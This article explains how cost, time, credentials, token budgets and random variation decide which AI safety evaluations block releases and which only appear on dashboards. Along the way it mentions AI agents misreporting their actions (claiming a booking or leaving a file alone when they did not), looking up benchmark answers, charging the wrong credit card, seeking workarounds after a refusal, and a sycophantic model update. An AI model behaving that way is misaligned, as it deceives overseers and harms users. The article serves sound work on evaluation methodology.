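# How infrastructure constraints shape which AI safety evaluations get run

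## What evaluations, release gates and dashboards are

An AI safety evaluation, or eval, is a repeatable test that gives an AI model set tasks and scores its behavior to find out whether the model can do something dangerous or tends to do something harmful. AI companies run evaluations during training and before release. Evaluations are also run by government institutes, independent testers, and software teams that build products on models they did not train. A bad result can stop a release, become a paragraph that a manager reads before approving the release, or show up as a dip in a chart that nobody checks that week. Which of these happens depends partly on what the evaluation measures, but also a good deal on engineering details, such as how long the evaluation takes and whether the machine running it has the right access key.

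### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation usually consists of tasks, a model, a grader and a score. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. Testing a model that only answers questions requires little more, since the model takes in text and returns text, which the grader compares with what the evaluator expected. An agent is a model that works in steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a command line. It needs a scaffold, the software that gives it those tools, a memory and a loop to act in. A rollout, which Anthropic calls a "trial", is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. Evaluators usually run several rollouts per task, because the same agent can succeed on one and fail on the next, and then combine the grades into a score.

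A grader can read the transcript of a rollout or inspect the state of the environment afterward, and the two can disagree. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, but the database contains no reservation. In a safety evaluation, the evaluator may be looking for this kind of discrepancy, since an agent could delete a file and then report that it left the file alone.

The grader can be code, another language model (a model judge) or a person. Code is fast and cheap and gives the same verdict every time, but it tends to reject good answers in an unexpected form. A model judge can grade free-form answers, but it costs more and may mark the same answer differently on different days, so Anthropic advises checking it against human experts. Experts are the reference standard, but they are slow and expensive. Safety evaluations often need a model judge or a person, despite the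 expense, because a string comparison cannot determine, for example, whether an explanation was misleading.

Safety evaluations come in a few main kinds:

- A fixed question set puts the same questions to every model, for instance several hundred multiple-choice questions on virology.
- Agent tasks place the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and give it a job to carry out there.
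- In red teaming, people or other models hunt for inputs that get past a model's safeguards. It fits the word "repeatable" least well, because a good red-teamer changes approach as the attack goes on.
- A human uplift study compares people who have the model's help with people who have, say, only an internet search, to see whether the model makes a real difference to what they can do.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes all of these among its examples of evaluation methods. The chapter is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most capable models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Guidance on how to run the evaluations covers some methods more fully than others. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government evaluators, covers automatically graded evaluations, mostly of capability, but not agent tasks, red teaming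 or uplift studies. The network expects new outside evaluators to start with automatically graded evaluations.

### Code, product and model

"Testing the AI" can mean three different jobs, and people often present a claim about one as a claim about another.

Some tests cover only the code around a model. An agent's scaffold is ordinary software that parses the model's requests, checks permissions and runs commands. A programmer can test most of it without running a model, by giving the code a prewritten request and seeing what it does.

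A product built on a model consists of the model and the instructions, filters, tools and interface that a company has put around it. Google's *Introducing AI Evals* uses the example of ThemeBuilder, an imaginary web application in which a language model writes a company's motto and chooses its colour palette. If the ThemeBuilder team switches to a cheaper model, the output may get worse even though the team's own code hasn't changed, and only a test of the whole product will reveal this. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, tests at this level in its ARIA programme, where the object of evaluation is an "application" based on generative AI.

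Other evaluations test the model itself before release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, compares the large developers' safety policies, which commit them to evaluating whether a model is approaching a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon. These evaluations test a snapshot, a saved version of the model at one point in training.

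Agent evaluations can't separate a model from its scaffold, because a model needs one to run as an agent. The scaffold can matter a great deal. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 95% on one benchmark after researchers fixed the grading and tasks and used a less restrictive scaffold. A low score on a dangerous task may therefore reflect a poor scaffold rather than the limits of the model. The European Commission's chapter applies to models, not systems, but it still calls for risk assessments to consider the software that others may build the model into.

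### One change on its way to release

Most automated testing infrastructure developed around ordinary code. In continuous integration (CI), servers automatically build and test software each time someone proposes a change.

Suppose a developer working on a coding agent rewrites the part of its shell tool, which lets the agent run commands, that reads file paths. The developer sends the new version to the project's repository as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect. A CI server builds the software with the change, runs the automated tests and posts the results next to the pull request. A colleague reads the code. If the colleague approves and the required tests pass, the developer merges the change into the main version. That night the server runs a longer batch of tests on everything merged that day, and if one fails, somebody has to work out which change caused the failure.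 Days or weeks later the team packages a release candidate, a version that might ship, tests it again and releases it.

Bugs get more expensive the later they are found, as Tannenbaum explains in *Continuous Integration*, an account of practice at Google, so it helps to test early. But engineers have to wait for tests that run before a merge, and their time is expensive too. Tannenbaum's rule of thumb is to run "only fast, reliable ones" before the merge. Slower and less reliable tests run afterward, which means that some bugs get merged and have to be removed later.

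A new model goes through a looser version of this process. There may be no pull request, only a training run that periodically produces a snapshot. The European Commission's chapter still arranges testing in much the same way, with lighter evaluations, such as automated ones, at trigger points that the developer defines by elapsed time or training compute, and a full risk assessment at least once before the model goes on the market.

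### Gates, sign-offs and dashboards

A release gate is a check whose failure stops a code change or a model release until someone fixes the problem or overrides the check. On GitHub, where much of the world's software is developed, an administrator creates a gate by marking a check as required, and the site then blocks a pull request from being merged until the check passes. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a status of "skipped" or "neutral" also satisfies the requirement, so a change can be merged even if the test never ran. By default, the requirement does not apply to the repository's administrators, but a setting extends it to them.

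With a manual sign-off, a named person must look at a result before release, but a bad score doesn't block the release automatically. CI systems can enforce this step. GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* describes jobs that wait until a reviewer approves or rejects them. According to an older page, GitHub's *About environments*, up to six people or teams can be listed as reviewers, and only one of them needs to approve. A reviewer can still approve a job after seeing a terrible score, and administrators can skip the review by default, according to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*. For a whole model, the sign-off is more likely to be a meeting, and the people in it can weigh a warning and go ahead anyway, as OpenAI did in 2025 with an update to GPT-4o that it soon withdrew for being sycophantic.

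A dashboard displays evaluation results over time but doesn't block anything by itself, so nobody needs an override to proceed after a bad result. People can still decide to hold a release because of what it shows. In a mailing-list thread of the open-source project Kubernetes, *proposal to add a kubeadm PR blocking test job for k/k* (2024), a developer remarks that certain tests officially labelled "informing" had in practice already been blocking releases, because nobody wanted to ship a broken upgrade command.

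The terms "release gate" and "dashboard" describe what happens by default more than the eventual outcome. The default matters because everyone may be too busy to act when a check fails, in which case a gate holds the release but a dashboard alone lets it go out.

### What a check needs in order to block automatically

To work as an automatic gate, a check has to finish in time, be affordable to run as often as the gate requires, run with the credentials available at that point, and rarely fail by chance.

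The time available for an evaluation depends on where its gate sits in the release process. Before a merge, people are waiting for the result, so even a delay of minutes matters. OpenShift is a platform for running applications. Its developers build a candidate version several times a day and, according to their published testing rules, want any test that can block a candidate to finish within two to four hours. A gate on a model that ships every few months could in principle allow weeks for an evaluation.

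The total cost of an evaluation depends on how often it runs. A $50 evaluation is a trivial expense once a month, but a project that ran it on 40 pull requests a day would spend $2,000 a day, and more if developers pushed several versions of each. OpenShift's developers call pre-merge testing their most expensive kind of testing because it tests each change in isolation.

Credentials are easy to overlook because they are unrelated to a test's quality. A CI system stores secrets, such as the key to a paid model service, and gives them only to trusted jobs because unreviewed code might steal them. A test that needs a secret may therefore have to wait until after review, even if it is fast and cheap. Tannenbaum reports that the team behind Google Takeout, a data-export tool, had to delay its end-to-end tests until after review because they used protected accounts.

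A flaky test is one that sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. OpenShift requires blocking tests to have a flake rate below 1%, but even low rates add up across many tests. If a project has 50 required tests that each fail by chance 1% of the time, and the failures are independent, about 40% of good changes will trigger at least one false alarm. Engineers then lose hours on faults they did not cause, and before long someone disables the test.

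The conditions also conflict with one another. The standard way to reduce noise is to run the evaluation more times and average the results, which takes longer and costs more.

### Two invented checks

The developer who rewrote the shell tool works on a project with a test that gives the tool a forbidden path, such as a file of passwords, and checks that the tool refuses it. The test involves no model, runs in two seconds, costs practically nothing, needs no secret and gives the same result every time. The team makes it a required check on every pull request, so if the rewrite has broken the refusal, it can't be merged.

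The same company also has an evaluation that takes two days to run. It gives the agent long tasks in a sandbox containing a forbidden file that would make the work easier, and measures how often the agent looks for a workaround after being refused access. A model judge reads the transcripts, and experts check a sample. If one run consists of 1,000 rollouts and costs $5,000, running it on 40 pull requests a day would cost $200,000 daily, and every developer would wait two days for an answer. The evaluation also needs a key to the model, and perhaps access to an unreleased snapshot that the company would never expose to unreviewed code.

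Money could solve some of this, but results would still vary by chance. If the agent tries to get round the refusal in 2% of rollouts, a run of 1,000 rollouts will contain 20 attempts on average. If the gate fails any run with more than 25 attempts, an unchanged agent will fail about one run in nine, even if the rollouts are independent. Raising the limit to 35 makes false alarms very rare, but then an agent whose true rate has risen to 3% will still pass more than four times in five. So the team runs the evaluation before each model release and plots the result on a dashboard. If the company's procedures require it, a named person reads the result and signs.

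Smaller checks that run a model can also be hard to use as gates. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, by the Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026), recommends tests of an agent's behaviour that take seconds, such as checking whether it searches the web when someone asks about today's weather. But it advises against blocking pull requests on single runs, because the model's behaviour varies, and suggests tracking the pass rate over batches.

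It makes sense to gate the release on a test of the path parser, because the developer changed the parser and not the model. Re-testing the same model for two days would mostly have produced noise. But the path test cannot show whether the agent, once refused, would write a script to copy the file instead, and a person deciding on a release would probably rather have that result than the path test's.

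None of the four conditions concerns how much a result would help that person. A team can add that requirement if it wants to, as OpenShift's developers do by putting "useful" first on their list for blocking tests. But NAAIMES warns that automating grading can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable". A check is informative here if its result would probably differ between a model that is safe to release and one that is not. The open question is whether time, price, credentials and chance tend to help informative checks reach the gate, keep them out, or select checks regardless of how informative they are.

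## How the cost of a run decides how often it is run

Of the conditions that can keep an evaluation out of a release gate, price is the easiest to put a number on. Over a whole development cycle, the bill for one evaluation is roughly:

*total cost = cost of building the test + versions × tasks × repeats × (model cost + grading cost + machine time)*

The cost of an evaluation is roughly the number of tasks multiplied by the repeats per task, the number of versions tested, and the price of each rollout. Doubling both the tasks and the repeats quadruples the cost of testing each version, so rollouts at a couple of dollars each can add up to tens of thousands of dollars.

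Versions are the snapshots or code changes that the team tests. Tasks usually number a few dozen or a few hundred in an agent evaluation, and sometimes thousands in a fixed question set. Repeats are the rollouts per task, and a team needs more of them when its results vary more by chance. Machine time is the cost of renting the computers where the agent works.

Model cost is the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) multiplied by the price per token. Both vary widely. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, note that agents often use hundreds of thousands of tokens in a single rollout. In September 2025 they paid $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written for Claude Opus 4.1, compared with $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

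PaperBench is an OpenAI test in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues estimated in *PaperBench* (2025) that a 12-hour rollout on one paper cost $400 in model fees and that a model judge could grade it for $66. Renting the graphics processor adds about $18, which brings the total to about $484 per paper, or $9,680 for all 20. The EvalEval Coalition, which promotes shared formats for evaluation results, puts the total at about $9,500 in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

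Grading is a small part of that cost only because the team chose a cheap model as the judge. With OpenAI's larger o1 model, grading would cost about $830 a paper, twice as much as the rollout. A human expert needs tens of hours to grade a paper. Machine time can also be a large expense, accounting for about half of the $5,500 cost of a run on MLE-bench, where agents train models for 75 data-science competitions.

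A team pays to build a test once, however many model versions it then tests. For PaperBench, this meant writing a grading scheme for each paper with one of the paper's original authors, which took several weeks per paper. The building cost therefore affects whether a test exists more than how often anyone runs it. The cost recurs when models do too well on a test for it to remain useful. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* now lists CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published computational results, as solved.

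### What published runs cost

The best-documented case in the EvalEval Coalition's April 2026 accounting of evaluation costs is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public, Princeton-run comparison of agents. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts across nine models and nine benchmarks. Each rollout cost less than two dollars, but the total covered only one run of each model-benchmark combination. Running each combination eight times would cost roughly $320,000.

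The most expensive single run cost $2,829, before any discount for text the model had already processed. It tested an agent built on OpenAI's o3 on GAIA, a set of 165 questions answered by searching the web and reasoning about the results. The agent got 28.5% of the questions right.

It was also an outlier. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the median cost at $140 for a GAIA run and about $800 for taking one agent through most of HAL's benchmarks.

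Any of HAL's prices may also be too high. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recomputed the cost of 133 runs from HAL's published logs and found the reported figures 36.5% too high overall, because the software had counted some model calls twice. About half of the runs were listed at exactly double their real cost, and about a third were correct. HAL's maintainers confirmed the problem but had not recalculated the prices by early November 2026. Liu did not recompute GAIA, so its $2,829 price could be correct or double the real cost.

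Ndzomga's total of about $46,000 for 242 runs uses costs from HAL's own records, and Ndzomga is a co-author of the HAL paper. The total may well share an error with HAL's $40,000, though the EvalEval accounting treats it as an independent reproduction.

These prices are also old. PaperBench's prices come from an agent running o1, a model from December 2024, with o3-mini as the judge. HAL has stopped adding models while its team studies reliability, but some of its later entries cost far less. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 74.5% on GAIA for $178, with the same scaffold as the $2,829 run.

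*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in March 2026, reports that an attempt at one of AISI's hacking tasks cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. At that average, a suite of 71 such tasks with five attempts at each would cost about $3,550 per model.

### From every change to once a release

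Suppose a developer produces 50 candidate versions of a model on the way to a release. Running a $9,500 evaluation on all of them costs $475,000. Running it only on the final version saves 98% of that and gives the same information about the version that ships. But if the final version fails, the developer won't know which earlier step introduced the problem, and by then the release date is close.

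When a run costs too much, evaluators tend to test fewer model versions before they cut tasks or repeats. Skipping a version doesn't affect the quality of the remaining results, whereas cutting tasks or repeats makes every result less trustworthy.

The table below is for a hypothetical team that releases every 90 days, handles 40 code changes a day and can spend $100,000 per release on one test. The prices come from Ndzomga and the EvalEval accounting.

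| Test | Cost of one run | Runs for $100,000 | Possible frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service), median run | $22 | 4,545 | Every change |
| GAIA, median run | $140 | 714 | About eight times a day |
| GAIA, most expensive run | $2,829 | 35 | Every two or three days |
| MLE-bench | $5,500 | 18 | Every five days |
| PaperBench | $9,500 | 10 | Every nine days |
| PaperBench, eight repeats | $76,000 | 1 | Once a release |

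Most of these tests measure general ability rather than safety, although Starace and colleagues propose PaperBench as a measure of autonomy, which several companies' safety policies cover. Safety evaluations that use agents have the same cost structure.

For the largest developers, evaluation costs little compared with training. The EvalEval accounting puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, so even the $475,000 plan would add less than 1%. A company testing its own model also pays for computing time rather than the public price per token. Price alone probably doesn't stop such a company from testing 50 snapshots, but it explains much better why start-ups, open-source projects and academic groups skip some evaluations.

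Money doesn't remove every limit. Starace and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to run PaperBench on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but couldn't finish because Anthropic restricted how fast they could call the model.

Researchers who publish benchmarks say that cost affects how much they run. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, ran each model once, as the older OSWorld test did. The paper attributes that practice partly to cost, which could reach thousands of dollars per model, and partly to the expectation that repeat runs would change the results little with more than 300 tasks. A release manager might weigh the money differently but would also be tempted to skip repeat runs.

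### Shorter tests

The obvious remedy is to make the test smaller, which works very well for fixed question sets. The EvalEval accounting cites work on HELM, Stanford's broad test of language models, in which researchers cut the computing needed by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models.

One way to reduce the cost of a run is to choose its questions carefully. A question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, doesn't help rank them. Statisticians can measure how useful a question is for ranking with *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that a model gets it right. This value is largest when *p* is one half and shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1. Using methods of this kind, researchers cut MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, from 14,000 questions to 100 and estimated the full score to within about 2%. Another way is coarse-to-fine testing,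 in which every model takes a short test and only the top scorers take the long one.

Agent tests shrink by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. They start with fewer tasks, so there are fewer to remove, and each remaining task is still a long rollout with its own random variation. Scaffolds also make the tests harder to shrink, because a task that separates models well in one scaffold may not do so in another.

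Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. Across seven benchmarks, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and preserved the agents' rankings. When Ndzomga tested selection methods on agents whose scaffolds had not been used to choose the tasks, the best method still ordered about 90% of agent pairs correctly.

Predictions of the actual scores worsened much more for unfamiliar scaffolds. Ndzomga measured their accuracy with R², which is 1 when the short test predicts the full score perfectly and 0 when it does no better than guessing the average. R² fell from 0.90 to 0.65. Ndzomga advises against using the method to make absolute claims about what an agent can do.

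Deciding whether to release a model often requires such a claim. Suppose a full test has 2,000 scenarios and the model does something dangerous, such as wiping a backup, in ten of them, a failure rate of 0.5%. Randomly cutting the test a hundredfold leaves 20 scenarios, with about a 90% chance that they include none of the ten, so the short test would usually show a failure rate of zero. A threefold cut leaves 667 scenarios and will almost certainly catch a failure, but typically only three or four, so the estimate is rough.

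Choosing scenarios for their value in ranking makes this worse. If earlier models behaved safely in 99.5% of attempts at a scenario, *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.005, one-fiftieth of its maximum, so Ndzomga's filter would remove that scenario and all others where failures are rare. It would also remove tasks that almost no earlier agent could do, which is where a dangerous new ability would first appear.

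The safer of two models can still rank first through all of this, but its rank doesn't show whether it fails once in 200 attempts or once in 20,000.

Short tests remain useful for comparing today's version with yesterday's, because that only requires ranking the two. They are better suited to tracking changes over time than to checking whether a model has crossed a fixed limit. A developer could also use a ranking to argue that a new model is safe, if a full assessment had found an older model safe and the new one scored no higher on dangerous tasks. That argument weakens as soon as the new model scores higher.

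The evidence is mixed on how much clever selection helps. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) cites research in which simple random samples did about as well, particularly for systems the researchers had no earlier data on. But Ndzomga found random subsets of agent tasks too erratic to rely on, because they were good on average but sometimes poor.

Evaluators can also drop the expensive part of the task. OpenAI offers a version of PaperBench, called Code-Dev, that grades the agent's code without running it. This roughly halves the cost of the rollouts and cuts grading from $66 to $10 a paper. But o1's scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48, so one score accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the other. Starace and colleagues recommend Code-Dev as a noisy first indication.

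*EarlyEval* (2026) explores another way to save, by stopping a rollout once its outcome looks predictable from the records of earlier agents. That could work well for routine comparisons, but it could miss a new model's recovery late in a task, where earlier models never recovered.

### Budgets that stop the agent too early

Evaluators already stop most agents early in a cruder way, by limiting the tokens, steps, time or money for each attempt. An agent that hits the limit usually fails the task.

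In *More compute, more capability*, AISI tested how much this matters by giving agents far larger token budgets. Agents solved about 8% of the short hacking tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. AISI also estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the newest models, the horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

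Longer tasks need more tokens, in rough proportion to the time a person would take. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. In AISI's simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

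Running an evaluation with a small token budget can make a model look safer than it is. AISI's March post gives the example of a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts with 2 million tokens and might succeed in 30% with 50 million. If a company's safety policy sets its limit between those two rates, the model would pass the cheaper evaluation but fail the more expensive one.

A low-budget run is still useful. If the agent succeeds, it has the ability, and would still have it with a larger budget. If it fails, either the model couldn't do the task or the budget ran out. A low-budget run can therefore justify holding a release much better than going ahead with one. A developer could sensibly run one on every snapshot to look for warning signs, as long as nobody treats a failure as grounds for release.

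Bigger budgets don't help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, give the full results behind AISI's post, with up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They compared each benchmark's usual budget with a much larger one:

- On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, scores rose by about 12 percentage points on average. The gains differed widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.
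- On two software engineering benchmarks the gains were 1.3 and 0.3 points.
- On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, the score rose by 0.3 points.

AISI's post gives a much larger figure for software engineering, about 25%, but it compares budgets of 1 million and 10 million tokens. Published tests on those benchmarks already allow up to 7 million or 16 million tokens, so the usual budgets seem adequate there, at least for the models McFadyen and colleagues tested.

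On AISI's short hacking tasks, by contrast, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) similarly found that larger budgets raised scores on an offensive security benchmark but brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive one. Small budgets seem to underestimate models most in offensive hacking, one of the areas where a safety team most needs to avoid an underestimate.

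Finding the highest score a model can reach gets expensive quickly. In AISI's data, success rises by about the same amount each time the budget doubles, so each further gain takes twice as much extra budget as the one before. The right budget is also larger for newer models, which make better use of extra tokens. joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, argues that PaperBench's time limit was reasonable for the models of April 2025, which stopped making progress after a few hours, but that models from a year later could use much more time. The $9,500 may now pay for too little work to show what a current model can do.

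### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Some evaluations can't be run on demand at any price. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work similar to the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The study had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, which comes to more than 22,000 hours of paid attendance in a laboratory equipped for moderately hazardous biological work.

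Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues had expected about 40% to finish with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely for those models and those beginners, but a moderate one remains possible.

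Such a trial fits poorly into a release schedule. This one began on 26 June 2025. The participants with AI got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended, so the models being tested changed partway through. The paper appeared in February 2026, after both companies had released newer models. The organizers also needed an ethics board's approval, safety training for every participant and laboratory space for 153 people.

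Cheaper tests had produced more alarming results. According to a METR (2026) post by one of the people who ran the trial, o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI did better on computer-based tasks than beginners with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. The results don't strictly conflict, since handling live cells takes skills that a written answer doesn't.

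A token limit tends to hide danger, but a written biology test may exaggerate it, so evaluators should not assume that a cheap test always understates danger. A trial that takes most of a year can still help by showing how far to trust the quick tests a company runs in the meantime.

### Falling prices and automated audits

The problem might seem temporary because running a model is quickly getting cheaper. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. The GAIA prices fit this estimate. The o3 run cost 16 times as much as the run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released five months after o3, and the o3 run scored less than half as well. This comparison exaggerates the trend, because the o3 run was unusually expensive and HAL may have counted some of its cost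 twice, but double counting can't explain most of a sixteenfold gap.

As token prices fall, a test suite that a team could afford to run only before each release may become affordable to run weekly or nightly two years later, with no change to the suite. Cheaper tokens help much less with testing what the newest model can do. If tokens become ten times cheaper but evaluators raise the limit per attempt from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens to keep up with the models, an attempt that uses its whole budget costs twice as much as before.

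Cottier expected thorough and timely evaluation to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. The argument for paying is that an expensive evaluation can show today what many users will soon be able to do cheaply with a model.

Models have also taken over part of the testing work. PaperBench uses a model to do grading that would take an expert tens of hours per paper. The model agreed fairly well with human graders, scoring 0.83 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Kapoor and colleagues used a model to help read HAL's logs, and found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online and charging flights to the wrong credit card. Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, automates more of the process. A person describes a situation in a few sentences, one model probes the model under test by playing the user and simulating the tools, and another model grades the transcript.

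Using one model to audit another cuts the cost of building and grading tests. Teams still have to pay to run the model being tested, and they also pay for the auditing model's tokens. If new scenarios cost almost nothing to write, teams may write many more of them, so total spending may not fall. Someone also has to check the auditing model's work, particularly if its verdict can block a release.

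Some new evaluations need no new rollouts. The HAL leaderboard had recorded about half of one agent's customer-service rollouts as failures without grading them, and Liu graded them from the stored logs without running the agent again. A safety team can also use old transcripts to answer a new question, such as whether an agent ever looked for a way around a refusal. A new snapshot has no transcripts yet, so the team has to pay for the rollouts first.

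## How random variation keeps evaluations from blocking releases

If rollouts cost less, a team could run an evaluation more often, but the results would vary. Suppose a gate blocks any model that scores below 93%, and an unchanged model scores 95% on Monday and 92% on Tuesday. The gate will block a sound release on Tuesday. This variation, or nondeterminism, can come from the model, the servers that run it, the grader or the test machines, and fixing one source often does nothing about the others.

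### Sampled tokens and rounded numbers

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software running the model normally picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which should make the output repeatable.

Agents are especially sensitive to these picks because every later step builds on the earlier text. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems for agents to fix in real software. The study ran each of 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times, for 60,000 rollouts in all. Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The half of the combinations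 that used a temperature of zero varied about as much as the rest.

In one pair of rollouts at temperature zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens. It then planned to search for a particular piece of code in one rollout and to check the project's source in the other. In the first, it looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

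*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) attributes this variation to rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but it gets 0.1 if it cancels the two large numbers first. A model server processes users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times, which is enough to change which token ranks first when two are almost tied.

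Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked an open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". That difference is harmless, but small differences can add up to a different score. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a small reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% with the batch size and with the number and type of processors, even though the software always chose the most likely token.

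Refusals vary too, though less evenly. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small open models 876 harmful requests, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. (A seed sets the sequence of random picks, so reusing it should reproduce them.) Each response was judged "refuse", "partial" or "comply", and 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, got more than one verdict. At temperature zero, 5% to 12% still did. Nearly 90% of the copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm, so much of the instability seems to come from requests where the right answer is itself unclear. Larsen tested no models above 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may well be steadier. But one request for harmful instructions got three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full ones, so a test that used this request only once could have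 recorded any of the three verdicts.

### Hosted models and model judges

A company that tests its own snapshot knows that the model has stayed the same, but a team that calls someone else's model over the internet may not. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which proposes a method for testing agents, gives the example of an agent that sends 93% of support tickets to the right department on Monday but only 71% by Wednesday, because the provider has updated the model without notice. These percentages are illustrative rather than measured, and the paper gives no figures for how often such updates happen or how much they usually matter.

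A team can check whether a silent model update lowered its score by rerunning the old version of its product on the same day. If the old version's score has also fallen, the team's own change probably didn't cause the drop. More runs of the new version alone don't help, because they only measure the updated model more precisely. Providers often sell access to dated versions of a model that they promise not to change, which protects a team until the provider retires that version.

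A model judge can change in the same way, and it also makes mistakes when it hasn't changed. Larsen had two judges apply the same instructions to the same answers. They agreed 89.1% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (kappa discounts chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). For one model, the first judge found unstable verdicts on 32% of requests and the second on 27%. Another model seemed unstable on 81 requests at temperature zero, but judge noise alone accounted for at least nine of them.

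### Test machines that run out of time or memory

An agent evaluation also depends on the computers where the agent works. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents complete tasks at a command line. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system enforced these amounts as hard limits and killed any environment that exceeded them, even briefly. Anthropic then ran the same model on the same tasks under six settings, ranging from those strict limits to no limits.

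With the strict ceiling, 5.8% of tasks failed because of the infrastructure. This fell to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and to 0.5% without a ceiling. The agent's score hardly changed up to three times the recommendation, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that it began to climb, and with no ceiling it was 6 points higher than with the strict one. At that level, the extra memory also allowed approaches that would have crashed with less. On one task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science tools, which works on a machine with plenty of memory but runs out of memory on a small one before the agent starts writing its solution.

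The effect is smaller for lighter tasks. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic's staff have noticed that pass rates drift with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they haven't measured this. A company can set aside machines for its own evaluations, but an outside evaluator usually can't do this for someone else's model.

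Like a small token budget, a tight memory limit can make a model look safer than it is. If a hacking agent runs out of memory halfway through an attack, the log records a failed attack.

Benchmark maintainers have started to remove this noise. In May, Terminal-Bench's maintainers (2026) revised 28 tasks, and the largest gains came where earlier failures had been due to changes in a task's dependencies, unsuitable machine limits or faulty specifications. Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses Anthropic's method to set resources and gives every task eight hours, so the leading models rarely run out of time. This improves the measurement but makes the benchmark harder to use for blocking releases, because one slow task could now take twice the four hours that OpenShift allows a blocking test.

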